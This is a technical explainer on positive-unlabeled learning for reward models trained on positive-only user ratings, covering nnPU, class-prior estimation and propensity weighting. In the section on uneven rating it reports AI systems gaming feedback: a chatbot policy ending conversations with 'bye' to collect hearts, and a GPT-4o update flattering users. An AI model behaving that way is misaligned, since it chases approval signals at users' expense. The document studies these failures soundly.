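Even with many hidden positives, counting unrated responses as bad is harmless under four conditions. The developer must use only the order of responses to the same prompt, as in best-of-N selection. No difference in propensity between two such responses may outweigh their difference in quality, which is guaranteed if propensity is constant within each prompt. The approvals must go to good responses. Finally, the model must have enough capacity and data to learn $g$ accurately, and it needs more data as $h$ grows. The bounds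 that Menon and colleagues derived in 2015 for balanced error and AUC worsen by a factor of $1/(1-h)$, which is about 1.5 in the example and 10 if nine out of ten unrated responses are good.

Policy training with a penalty has a stricter requirement because it uses the gaps between rewards. Under the same conditions, the optimal policy still improves on its starting point, but it matches the policy trained on true labels only if the developer corrects those gaps. When $c$ is the same for all prompts, the developer can do this by using predicted probabilities as rewards and rescaling them.

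The condition on propensity is the hardest to verify. The log determines only the product $e \times q$ for each response, just as it determines only $\alpha c$ for the pool. Bekker and colleagues point out that if any response can have any propensity, the data cannot distinguish a low propensity from low quality.

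## How can a model learn when no output is known to be bad?

The loss for a good-or-bad classifier has two parts, one averaged over good responses and one over bad ones. Positive-only feedback supplies good responses but no confirmed bad ones. Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning estimates the missing part by subtracting the good responses' share from the loss on the whole pool of responses.

### Subtracting the good responses from the pool

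Let $f(x,a)$ be the classifier's score, with $\ell(f)$ the cost when the label is "good" and $\ell(-f)$ the cost when it is "bad". The *risk*, which is the average loss under the true labels, is

$$R = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}[\ell(f)] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}[\ell(-f)].$$

The rated responses give an estimate of the average over good responses, provided that they are typical of good responses in general (the SCAR assumption). The average over bad responses has no data behind it. But the pool is a mixture of good and bad in the proportions $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$, so calling the whole pool bad costs

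$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{pool}}[\ell(-f)] = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}[\ell(-f)] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}[\ell(-f)].$$

Solving for the last term and putting it into the risk gives

$$R = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}[\ell(f)] + \Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{pool}}[\ell(-f)] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}[\ell(-f)]\Big).$$

The right-hand side can be estimated without any response known to be bad. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, credit the idea to du Plessis and colleagues, who published it for symmetric losses in 2014 and for general losses in 2015. The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that for a fixed classifier and the correct $\alpha$, its average over repeated samples equals the true risk. Researchers abbreviate the method to uPU.

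The 1,000-response example confirms the arithmetic. The useful classifier from the previous section passes 90% of good responses and 20% of bad ones, or 480 responses in all. If we counted every response in the pool as bad, the classifier's error would be 0.48. Good responses account for $0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.36$ of that, which leaves 0.12 for the 120 bad responses that pass. Adding 0.04 for the 40 good responses the classifier rejects gives the true error of 0.16.

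The subtraction also removes the superfluous penalty that convex losses add when a developer only reweights the two sets. For the logistic loss, $\ell(f) - \ell(-f) = -f$, so the risk simplifies to

$$R = \mathbb{E}_{\text{pool}}\big[\log(1+e^{f})\big] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}[f].$$

Training lowers scores across the pool and raises them on approved responses, and $\alpha$ sets the balance.

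### Which responses form the pool

The "unlabeled" sample in the formula must come from the whole pool, including the 80 rated responses, so its name is misleading. Suppose a developer uses only the 920 unrated responses, of which 35% are good, compared with 40% of the whole pool. The useful classifier passes 408 of the 920, or 0.443, and the formula gives $0.443 - 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.123$ instead of 0.16.

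In their 2025 benchmark of PU algorithms, Wang and colleagues call this mismatch *internal label shift* and offer two equivalent repairs. The simpler one puts the rated responses back, so that they count both as good examples and as members of the pool. The other keeps the sets apart and changes the weights:

$$R = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}\big[\ell(f) - (1-c)\,\ell(-f)\big] + (1-\alpha c)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{unrated}}[\ell(-f)].$$

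For the example, this gives $0.04 - 0.288 + 0.408 = 0.16$.

In the case-control scenario, where the unlabeled responses are drawn as a separate sample, the original formula applies unchanged. Kato, Kozai and Inokuchi (2025) point out in *PUATE* that case-control methods can also handle a single log, since case-control is the more general setting for classification. This holds once the rated responses are added back to the unlabeled pool.

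The mistake has little effect when ratings are rare. If users rate 0.6% of outputs, as in the coding-assistant logs, removing the rated ones hardly changes the mixture. The effect grows as feedback accumulates. Wang and colleagues found that the accuracy of uncorrected methods fell as the number of known positives grew, even though the extra labels added information. On one version of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, putting the positives back raised uPU's accuracy from 80.2% to 85.9%.

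### Losses below zero

Subtraction can produce a negative estimate of a risk, even though the true risk cannot be negative. A negative estimate is very unlikely for a classifier fixed in advance. With independent samples of 80 approved and 1,000 pool responses, the concentration inequality behind Kiryo and colleagues' analysis puts the chance of a negative bad-response part below 1 in 10,000 for the useful classifier.

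Training doesn't evaluate a classifier fixed in advance, though. It searches for the classifier with the lowest estimate, and a flexible network can find one by memorizing the 80 rated responses. Suppose that it passes exactly those 80 and rejects everything else. The pool pass rate is 0.08 and the pass rate on rated responses is 1, so the estimated risk is

$$0.4 \times 0 + (0.08 - 0.4 \times 1) = -0.32.$$

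The memorizing network wrongly rejects the 320 hidden positives, an error of 0.32 on the log, and it would reject every new response. Yet by this measure it is far better than the useful classifier, which scores 0.16.

An unbounded loss makes the problem worse. With the logistic loss, raising an already high score on one rated response by 1 point adds about 0.001 to the pool term and subtracts 0.005 from the approved term, so the estimate falls by about 0.004. Training can keep raising the score, which lowers the estimate without limit.

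Kiryo and colleagues' remedy is to stop the bad-response part from going below zero:

$$\tilde R = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}[\ell(f)] + \max\Big\{0,\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{pool}}[\ell(-f)] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}[\ell(-f)]\Big\}.$$

This is the non-negative risk, or nnPU. In practice, training computes the bracketed difference for each small batch of data:

1. If the difference is at or above zero (or a small negative tolerance), take an ordinary step that lowers the full unbiased risk.
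2. If it is below, ignore the rest of the loss and take a step that *raises* the difference, with an optional reduction in step size.

The reverse step raises scores across the pool and lowers them on the rated responses, which undoes some of the memorization. This step matters more than the formula suggests, because the floor alone would not rule out the memorizing network. That network has a non-negative risk of zero, lower than the useful classifier's 0.16. The reverse step protects against such solutions by steering training away from them as the risk falls.

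Kiryo and colleagues demonstrated the effect on handwritten digits. They trained a small network to separate even from odd digits, using 100 digits known to be even and 59,900 unlabeled digits. For comparison, they trained the same network in the ordinary way on 100 even and 50 odd digits, so it had about 500 parameters for every labeled example. The uPU network's training loss, which is the unbiased estimate, kept falling and went below zero. Its loss on new digits started lower than the ordinary network's but ended higher. The nnPU network's training loss leveled off, and its final loss on new digits was the lowest of the three. With a linear model, which can't memorize in this way, uPU and nnPU gave identical results.

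In larger tests with 1,000 positives, nnPU beat ordinary training on three datasets and matched it on the fourth, a collection of newsgroup posts. The ordinary classifiers had only about 250 to 560 negatives. In theory, PU learning should do better than ordinary training with that few negatives when unlabeled data are plentiful.

### Entering each unrated response twice

Elkan and Noto proposed an alternative that avoids subtraction. Each rated response enters the training set once, as good. Each unrated response enters as two copies, one labeled good with weight $w$ and one labeled bad with weight $1-w$, where $w$ is the chance that the response is good given that nobody rated it. Bayes' rule gives this chance in terms of $g$, the classifier trained to separate rated from unrated responses:

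$$w(x,a) = \frac{(1-c)\,q(x,a)}{1-g(x,a)} = \frac{1-c}{c}\cdot\frac{g(x,a)}{1-g(x,a)}.$$

With $c = 0.2$, responses whose true chances of being good are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 get weights of 0.88, 0.44 and 0.08. The developer trains $g$, estimates $c$, computes the weights and trains a second classifier on the weighted copies. The method works with any training algorithm that accepts weights. In tests on records from a protein database, Elkan and Noto found that it outperformed the best earlier method, a support vector machine that penalized errors on positive and unlabeled examples differently.

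As long as $g$ stays below $c$, all the weights lie between 0 and 1 and the loss can't go negative. The risk of memorization is now in the preliminary classifier. If $g$ has memorized the 80 rated responses, it gives every unrated response a score near zero, so the weights fall to nearly zero and the second round of training counts unrated outputs as bad. Scoring each response with a classifier trained on other responses should prevent most of this.

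### Comparison with known negatives

It may seem that learning without negatives must be worse than learning with them, but a large pool can contain more information about bad responses than a small set of confirmed ones. Niu, du Plessis and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Comparisons of Positive-Unlabeled Learning against Positive-Negative Learning*, compared upper bounds on the estimation error of the two approaches. With $n_+$ known good responses, $n_u$ from the pool and $n_-$ known bad ones, PU learning has the tighter bound when

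$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_+}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_u}} < \frac{1-\alpha}{\sqrt{n_-}}.$$

The left side is the sampling error in the subtraction, and the right side is the sampling error from measuring the loss on bad responses directly. In the running example, the left side is $0.0447 + 0.0316 = 0.0763$. Ordinary learning with the same 80 positives would need about 62 known bad responses to match that error.

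| Share of good responses | Approved responses | Pool size | Known bad responses needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 80 | 1,000 | about 62 |
| 0.4 | 80 | unlimited | 180 |
| 0.4 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1,440 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 1,000 | about 3 |

The last row shows a problem for products built on strong models. When 80% of responses are good, the loss on bad responses is estimated as a small difference between two large, noisy numbers, and three confirmed bad responses give a better estimate than that subtraction.

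Niu and colleagues also analyzed the reverse case, learning from negative and unlabeled data. They proved that with unlimited unlabeled data, either this method or learning from positive and unlabeled data always has a tighter bound than ordinary learning. In the pool with 80% good responses, learning from 80 confirmed *bad* responses and the 1,000-response pool matches ordinary learning from the same 80 and about 220 confirmed good ones. A developer whose model is usually right should therefore collect complaints if possible. Complaints may also be easier to get, since negative messages outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one in the coding-assistant logs.

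These figures are only a guide, because they compare guarantees rather than measured errors. They also assume a symmetric loss, a known $\alpha$ and a model of limited flexibility. Kiryo and colleagues note that the bounds become uninformative if the model can fit anything.

### Estimating the share of good responses

The corrected risk requires $\alpha$, and double weighting requires $c$. Within a single log, either value can be calculated from the other because their product equals the share of rated responses, which is 0.08 here.

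The obvious approach is to train a classifier and count how many responses it passes. dos Reis, de Sousa and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying with Only Positive Training Data*, explain why this gives a biased answer. The useful classifier passes 48% of a pool that is 40% good. If the pool were 80% good it would pass 76%, and if the pool were 10% good it would pass 27%. The standard correction is

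$$\alpha = \frac{\text{pass rate} - \text{false-pass rate}}{\text{true-pass rate} - \text{false-pass rate}} = \frac{0.48-0.20}{0.90-0.20} = 0.40,$$

but measuring the false-pass rate requires known bad responses.

Elkan and Noto estimate $c$ as the average of $g$ over held-out rated responses. In their example, 20 such responses gave 0.193 when the true value was 0.2. The estimate is correct only if every rated response belongs to a type that is certain to be good, so that $g = c$ for all of them. Suppose $c$ is still 0.2, but the pool is an equal mix of responses with a 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 chance of being good. The average of $g$ over the rated ones is then 0.143, and the implied class prior is 0.70 instead of 0.50. Elkan and Noto also propose using the highest value of $g$ in the validation set. This requires only one type of response that is certain to be good, but it is much noisier because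 it depends on a single prediction.

Some assumption of this sort is unavoidable. In *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data*, Jain, White and Radivojac (2016) prove that approved and unlabeled data do not in general determine the class prior, which here is the share of good responses in the pool. The pool in the example is 40% good, but the data would fit equally well if it were 20% good and 80% bad, with a quarter of the bad responses distributed exactly like the good ones. The data only set an upper limit on the good share, equal to the largest share of the pool that could have the same distribution as the approved responses.

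Estimators return this upper limit. It equals the true class prior if the distribution of bad responses is not a mixture that includes the good distribution, a condition known as *irreducibility*. In practice, some kind of response must be almost never bad. If the true prior is 0.4 and the best kind of response is good only 80% of the time, the limit is $0.4/0.8 = 0.5$, which is too high by a quarter. People often disagree about the quality of an answer, so estimates for language-model outputs will probably tend to be too high.

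Measuring distributions over whole texts is impractical, but Jain and colleagues prove that a developer can use classifier scores instead. If the scores rank responses by how likely they are to be rated, replacing each text with its score leaves the class prior unchanged. Suppose 10% of held-out approved responses and 4% of the pool score above some high cut-off. If every response above the cut-off is good, the class prior is $0.04/0.10 = 0.4$.

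A few mistaken approvals change the estimated prior only slightly. If 5% of the approved responses are typical bad ones, an estimator that ignores them gives $0.4/0.95 \approx 0.42$ instead of 0.4. Jain and colleagues' method estimates the error rate and the prior together, but it also requires that some kind of response is almost never good.

Dos Reis and colleagues found that their own score-based method, PAT, was the fastest and most accurate practical estimator in most of their tests. When the two classes overlapped heavily, PAT lost accuracy, and a slower method that searches for a region with little overlap did better. Speed can also determine which estimator to use. *Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)* (2023) reports that three published estimators, KM1, KM2 and TIcE, did not scale to large datasets.

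### The effect of a wrong estimate

If the developer uses $\alpha'$ instead of the true $\alpha$, then with enough data, minimizing the corrected risk gives a response whose true chance of being good is $q$ an estimated chance of $(\alpha'/\alpha)\,q$. At $\alpha' = 0.08$, the share of responses that were rated, this estimate is $0.2q$, and the corrected loss is identical term by term to the loss that counts unrated outputs as bad. Counting unrated outputs as bad is therefore the corrected method with the lowest class prior consistent with the log. Under SCAR, any value between 0.08 and the true 0.40 corrects part of the distortion.

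Setting $\alpha'$ too high causes a different problem. At $\alpha' = 0.5$, a response whose true chance of being good is above 0.8 gets an implied probability above 1. The weight on its "bad" loss is then negative, so with a logistic loss, training can lower the total loss without limit by raising the response's score.

Even so, Kiryo and colleagues found in experiments that overestimating the class prior did less harm than underestimating it. They trained nnPU with priors from 20% too low to 20% too high. On handwritten digits, the correct value worked best, and underestimates hurt more than overestimates. The best value was 10% too high on the newsgroup posts and 20% too high on CIFAR-10. They attribute this to a larger prior pushing nnPU further away from uPU, which overfitted badly on all of these datasets. If they are right, a high prior acts as crude regularization, and a developer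 with a better way to stop overfitting might not benefit from it.

### Rating a random sample

A developer can avoid the irreducibility assumption by asking people to rate some unrated responses. If 200 of the 920 are picked at random and about 70 turn out to be good, the estimated share of hidden positives is 35%, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.35\times 0.65}{200}} \approx 0.034,$$

or about 7 percentage points either way at 95% confidence. The class prior then lies between 0.34 and 0.46. That is an error of at most 15%, within the range that Kiryo and colleagues tested. A classifier trained with a value from this interval would put its boundary at a true chance between 0.43 and 0.59, where the correct boundary is 0.5.

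The audit also resolves the ambiguity that a log cannot. In the alternative pool with only 100 good responses, the same 200 ratings would include about 4 good ones instead of 70. Elkan and Noto's protein records are a similar case. Domain knowledge suggested that about 10% of the unlabeled records were positive, and a manual check found 348 out of 4,906, or 7%.

The sample has to be random, and the raters have to apply the same standard as the users whose approvals make up the positive set. An expert who rejects plausible but subtly wrong answers will find fewer hidden positives than those users would.

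An audit of this size also produces about 130 confirmed bad responses. By Niu and colleagues' bound, 62 would have been enough to match PU learning in the example, so the developer may do better to train an ordinary classifier on the confirmed labels or combine them with the pool. But for a log with 1,000 approvals among 100,000 outputs, matching PU learning would take about 1,440 bad responses, and finding them would take about 2,400 ratings. Estimating the class prior would still take only 200.

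### How the methods compare now

The benefit of positive-unlabeled (PU) methods over counting unlabeled examples as bad can look very large. In *Noisy-Pair Robust Representation Alignment for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025), an ordinary cross-entropy classifier reaches 60.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 65.5% for uPU and 87.3% for nnPU. The cross-entropy classifier's F1 score is only 2.4 out of 100 because it rejects nearly every positive image. This is the cut-off problem from the previous section, and fixing it might remove much of the gap.

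Wang and colleagues compared 17 PU algorithms on two image collections and two smaller tabular datasets. They chose all settings without negative labels. No algorithm was best in every case, and some early, simple ones did well. The table gives accuracy on four image tasks, created by defining the positive class in two ways for each image collection.

| Method | CIFAR-10, case 1 | CIFAR-10, case 2 | ImageNette, case 1 | ImageNette, case 2 |
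|---|---|---|---|---|
| uPU | 80.2 | 66.2 | 71.1 | 60.4 |
| uPU, positives put back | 85.9 | 77.2 | 75.0 | 72.6 |
| nnPU | 82.0 | 74.3 | 75.6 | 69.8 |
| nnPU, positives put back | 85.5 | 77.7 | 76.5 | 74.4 |
| Dist-PU, positives put back | 87.1 | 72.6 | 72.0 | 60.4 |
| CVIR | 85.5 | 78.5 | 78.8 | 76.6 |

Dist-PU, which makes the predicted share of positives match the class prior, is the best algorithm on one task and among the weaker ones on another. CVIR, which trains on likely negatives picked from the unlabeled set, is more consistent. Using the right pool often matters more than choosing between uPU and nnPU. uPU, the older unbiased estimator, does surprisingly well, probably because Wang and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best validation score, a form of early stopping that limits overfitting.

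Without known negatives, a developer can choose that checkpoint by *proxy accuracy* or by measured AUC. Wang and colleagues use proxy accuracy, which is equivalent to the error formula from the previous section, $R = 2\alpha R_1 + R_X - \alpha$, computed on held-out approved responses and the pool. It correctly ranks the useful classifier (84% accurate) above one that calls everything bad (60%). Measured AUC needs no class prior but does not take the cut-off into account. On the first CIFAR-10 task, an algorithm called VPU reached 84.9% accuracy when the checkpoint was chosen by proxy accuracy and 65.7% when it was chosen by measured AUC, although its true AUC was slightly higher with measured AUC. Proxy accuracy suits a developer who wants a filter, and measured AUC suits one who wants a ranking.

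Published results often come from easier conditions than those of a real PU problem. Bekker and Davis observed that the usual evaluation assumes a fully labeled test set, which a real PU problem lacks. Many papers also use labeled negatives to choose settings. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, one algorithm, Holistic-PU, had 81.8% accuracy when its settings were chosen this way and 50.2%, no better than guessing, when they were not. *PU-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison, with 18 methods, 8 datasets and 2,880 evaluations, and shows how label frequency and selection bias affect the methods. Wang and colleagues object that *PU-Bench* also assumes a validation set with true labels, so its rankings may not hold for a product that records only approvals.

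The corrected risks are less useful for ranking. *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-unlabeled Data* (2026) tests how well methods order examples near the top of the list, where a cut-off would pass 10% to 20% of the negatives. In its comparisons, nnPU was never the best method or statistically tied with it, and methods that optimize the ranking directly did better. On house-number images with 10% positives, nnPU scored 0.15 and the best method scored 0.45. This fits the theory, because under SCAR the order is preserved without any correction, and nnPU's correction is aimed at placing the boundary. For best-of-N selection, where only the order matters, a ranking loss is probably the better starting point.

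Dai, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied the corrected risk and pseudo-labels separately in *A Closer Look to Positive-Unlabeled Learning from Fine-grained Perspectives*, then built a framework that uses both. Combining them is appealing because the class prior can keep the total number of positives realistic while the pseudo-labels identify which examples are positive. Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers trained on small datasets, a limitation that Wang and colleagues acknowledge, so it is weak evidence about which method will suit a reward model.

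## What if some good outputs are more likely to be rated than others?

The corrections described so far assume that rated responses are typical of good responses. When they are not, a classifier can rank a worse response above a better one. Evidence from deployed products suggests that ratings are rare and uneven.

### Who rates what

Explicit ratings usually cover a few percent of outputs at most. Nam and colleagues found thumbs ratings in only about 2% of conversations with Google's coding assistant. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes a public tool that writes review comments on research papers, whose users upvoted 1.5% of the comments and downvoted 1.0%. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages on Meta's chatbot receive a "Love" (heart emoji) reaction.

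Users also express opinions in their next message, but mostly when they are unhappy. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, and found no feedback in 82%, negative feedback in 17% and positive feedback in 1%. Praise is rare, according to Jin and colleagues, because satisfied users often just end the conversation. These shares depend on what counts as feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) counted rephrased requests and requests for clarification as negative feedback, and found feedback in more than half of user messages at later turns.

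Meta's Love reactions show how uneven rating can affect a reward model. Han and colleagues found that the reactions cluster in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and that users often leave one as a friendly way to end a chat. They trained a reward model on a million examples, labeling a response 1 if it received a Love reaction and 0 if it did not, so unrated outputs counted as bad. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a Love reaction. When ratings are this rare, the learned log-odds are close to $\log e + \log q$, where $e$ is the propensity and $q$ is the chance that the output is good. If the goodbyes were no better than other messages, a "bye" would therefore add as much reward as doubling $q$ from 0.45 to 0.9.

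Han and colleagues compared a baseline policy with two versions trained on increasing amounts of the Love reward. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% in the baseline to 2.0% and then 2.8%, and the most heavily trained version sometimes ended conversations for no reason. In a live test, that version received 28% more Love reactions than the baseline, while its score from a separate helpfulness reward model fell by 16%.

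The reaction rate can rise by 28% without any improvement in quality. If 80% of responses are good and users react to one good response in 800, the reaction rate is 0.1%. If they start reacting to one in 625, it rises to 0.128%, with the same share of good responses. Hearts do carry some information, since users who gave more of them on their first day were somewhat more likely to return the following week. Han and colleagues found that reward scores predicted changes in the reaction rate across ten models, with a correlation of 0.95. This is evidence that the reward model had learned to predict hearts, but it is little evidence that the model could recognize good answers. They also found it poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones.

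OpenAI had a similar experience in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release. OpenAI believes that several changes together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". This could mean that users rate agreeable answers more often, or that they judge them to be better. Correcting for propensity would help only in the first case.

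Refusals are a harder case, because users seldom approve of them even when refusing is right. Han and colleagues' reward model penalized valid refusals, and filtering the training data barely helped. Peng and colleagues found WildChat users complaining about correct refusals and used a language model to correct 572 such labels, out of about 186,000 training examples. Without those corrections, their smaller reward model's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 28.5% on prompts that call for a refusal and rose from 72.0% to 97.0% on harmless prompts that can look sensitive, so the model had mostly learned to prefer compliance.

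The same signal can also mean different things on different sites. Liu and colleagues found that in WildChat, the prompts that led to praise were of higher quality than average. In Chatbot Arena, where people come to test models, they were of lower quality, and many came from users praising a model for complying with an attempt to bypass its safety rules. A developer therefore can't safely estimate propensities on one product and use them on another. Some of that praise also went to harmful answers, and estimating how likely an output is to be rated doesn't correct a wrong rating.

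Code completion is a favorable case for counting ignored outputs as bad. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the code editor Cursor trains the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a suggestion that the user sees but does not accept earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

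$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model should show a suggestion only if $p$ is above 25%. A suggestion that is right 80% of the time, but that programmers accept in only 30% of the cases where it is right, has $p = 0.24$ and stays hidden. That may be the correct decision, because a suggestion that people ignore still distracts them. Acceptance is close to the real goal here, whereas a heart emoji is a loose proxy for a good answer. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$, users would have accepted about as many suggestions as before if they made the same number of requests.

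### Weighting each rating by its propensity

The selected-at-random (SAR) assumption of Bekker and colleagues allows propensity to vary with observed features such as topic, tone or position in the conversation, but not with how likely the response is to be good once those features are given. If propensity does depend on that likelihood, for instance because users press the button only when an answer delights them, Bekker and colleagues call the data *selected not at random*.

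Suppose for now that the developer knows the propensity $e_i$ of every rated response. A rated response with propensity 0.05 then stands for 20 good responses, of which 19 went unrated. Those 19 are somewhere in the unrated pile, where the loss wrongly counts them as bad. The remedy is to count the rated response as good with weight $1/e_i$ and as bad with weight $1 - 1/e_i$, which is negative and cancels the errors. Every unrated response counts as bad with weight 1:

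$$\hat R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left\{ s_i\left[\frac{1}{e_i}\,\ell(f_i) + \Big(1-\frac{1}{e_i}\Big)\ell(-f_i)\right] + (1-s_i)\,\ell(-f_i)\right\}.$$

To check that this works, take one response with quality $q$ and propensity $e$. It gets a rating with probability $eq$, so its expected contribution is

$$eq\left[\frac{1}{e}\,\ell(f)+\Big(1-\frac{1}{e}\Big)\ell(-f)\right]+(1-eq)\,\ell(-f) = q\,\ell(f)+(1-q)\,\ell(-f),$$

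which is its expected loss under the true labels. The ordinary weighting that researchers use for star ratings in recommendation, where each observed rating counts $1/e$ times, would not be enough here. Bad responses never receive an approval, so no weight on the approved responses can represent them.

Take a product that gives 100 good factual answers and 100 good chat replies. Users approve half of the good factual answers but only one good chat reply in twenty. (On Meta's chatbot the imbalance ran the other way, but the arithmetic is the same.)

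| | Good | Propensity | Rated | Weight as good | Estimated number of good | Weight as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 2 | 100 | −1 |
| Chat replies | 100 | 0.05 | 5 | 20 | 100 | −19 |

The five rated chat replies have a combined "bad" weight of −95, which cancels the 95 good chat replies that the loss counts as bad. A developer who assumed all good responses had the same propensity would use the average, $55/200 = 0.275$, and give every rating a weight of 3.6. The weights would still total 200, so the class prior would be exactly right. But they would represent 182 factual answers and 18 chat replies, so the classifier would be badly wrong about chat.

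A wrong estimate $\hat e$ acts like a wrong class prior, but separately for each kind of response. With enough data, the classifier learns $(e/\hat e)\,q$ instead of $q$. Estimates that are too low do more harm than estimates that are too high. If $\hat e = 0.1$ for chat replies, twice the true value, the classifier halves their apparent quality. If $\hat e = 0.025$, half the true value, the classifier doubles their apparent quality, so any reply whose true chance of being good is above 0.5 gets an implied probability above 1. Bekker and colleagues' formula for the bias has the same asymmetry, and errors in the estimate affect it only for good responses.

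Ranking tolerates larger errors in the estimated propensities, because only their ratio matters. The terse bug fix ($q = 0.8$, $e = 0.1$) has a 0.08 chance of being rated, and the friendly explanation ($q = 0.4$, $e = 0.3$) has a 0.12 chance. Dividing by the estimated propensities correctly ranks the fix above the explanation as long as the explanation's estimated propensity is more than 1.5 times the fix's. The true ratio is 3, so the estimated ratio can be too low by nearly a factor of two.

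The method fails when a propensity is zero. For example, if nobody ever approves a correct refusal, there is no rating to multiply. Han and colleagues relied on a separate safety reward model, trained on expert judgments, to keep their policy from learning that refusals are bad.

### Large weights

The estimate of 100 good chat replies is based on five ratings. If users decide independently, the number of rated chat replies has a standard deviation of about 2.2. Multiplied by the weight of 20, that gives an error of about 44 responses, compared with 10 for factual answers. There is a 12% chance that users will approve two or fewer of the good chat replies, which would make the estimate 40 or lower. The problem is worse for training, because the classifier has to learn what a good chat reply looks like from five texts, and any quirk they share gets a weight of 20. The larger weight also lets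 a flexible network reduce its loss more by memorizing the five texts. At Meta's rate, where one good response in 800 might get a heart, each rating would have a weight of 800.

*Clipping* is the simplest way to reduce the noise. The developer sets a maximum weight and lowers any weight above it to that maximum. However, this leaves more of the unrated good responses counted as bad, among the kinds of response that users rate least often. Clipping hardly helps in the chat example. A maximum of 10 lowers the average estimate to 50 and raises the typical error (bias and noise together) from 44 to 55. The best maximum, about 17, reduces the error only to 40.

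Clipping is more useful at very low propensities. If users approved one good chat reply in 200, the full weight of 200 would give an error of about 141 on a true count of 100. A maximum weight of 20 cuts the error to 91, mostly because the estimate now stays near 10. This prevents a single rating from dominating the loss, but the developer learns little about that group of replies.

*Doubly robust* estimation adds a model's guess about quality. It needs data that show which responses people judged, including those they judged bad. Let $o$ be 1 if someone judged the response and 0 otherwise, let $p$ be the chance of a judgment, and let $\hat q$ be a model's prediction of quality. The developer replaces the unknown label $y$ in the loss with

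$$\tilde y = \hat q + \frac{o}{\hat p}\,(y-\hat q).$$

Every response gets the model's prediction, and the judged ones add a weighted correction for the model's mistakes. If good and bad responses with the same features are equally likely to be judged, the error of $\tilde y$ is on average

$$\Big(1-\frac{p}{\hat p}\Big)(\hat q-q).$$

The combined estimate is unbiased if either the propensity or the quality prediction is right, which is why it is called doubly robust. When both are somewhat wrong, their errors multiply. Suppose half of the chat replies are good, the model predicts 60%, and the developer estimates $p$, the probability that a reply is rated, as 0.04 when it is 0.05. Weighting alone gives 62.5%, the model alone gives 60%, and the combination gives 47.5%.

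Adding a model's predictions to the weighting can also reduce noise, if the predictions are accurate enough. For example, suppose 100 of 200 chat replies are good and each reply has a known 5% chance of being rated. Weighting alone estimates the number of good replies with an error of about 44. Adding predictions of 0.5 for every reply lowers the error to 31, and adding predictions of 0.9 for the good replies and 0.1 for the bad ones lowers it to 6.

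Positive-only feedback rules this out. The log contains only $s$, which the two models together predict to be $\hat e\hat q$. Correcting the prediction with what the log does contain gives

$$\hat q+\frac{s-\hat e\hat q}{\hat e}=\frac{s}{\hat e}.$$

If a product collects only one kind of rating, the quality prediction cancels out of the doubly robust estimate. The result is ordinary propensity weighting, which is just as noisy as before and has no protection against errors in the estimated propensity $\hat e$. Doubly robust estimation therefore becomes useful once the product collects some ratings of both kinds.

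A language model judge is an obvious source for $\hat q$, but its mistakes may be concentrated where human feedback matters most. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in good answers and had models revise them with and without feedback describing the problem. In cases where only the revision made with feedback fixed the error, they asked a stronger model to compare the two revisions. It preferred the fixed one 81% of the time when a small model had written them, but only 55% of the time when a large model had. The errors that the large model could not fix without feedback are probably also hard to judge. The correction term can offset the judge's mistakes on average, but only if people rate enough of these hard responses.

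### Why the log cannot reveal the propensity

All of this assumes that the developer knows the propensities or has a good estimate of them. A log of approvals determines only the chance of a rating, $g = eq$, and not its two factors. If responses of some kind have an 8% chance of a rating, they may be good 80% of the time with users approving one good response in ten. They may equally be good 10% of the time with users approving eight in ten. The pairs (0.8, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8) predict exactly the same log, but they have very different implications for an unrated response. By Bayes' rule, its chance of being good is

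$$\frac{q(1-e)}{1-qe},$$

which is 78% in the former case and 2% in the latter.

Besides these two pairs, any quality $q$ from $g$ to 1 is possible for any response, with the propensity set to $g/q$. The possibilities range from users rating every good response, so that every unrated response is bad, to every response being good, so that the ratings reflect only users' habits in choosing what to rate. More data will make the estimate of $g$ more precise but won't narrow this range. Testing on held-out ratings won't help, because all of these explanations predict new ratings equally well.

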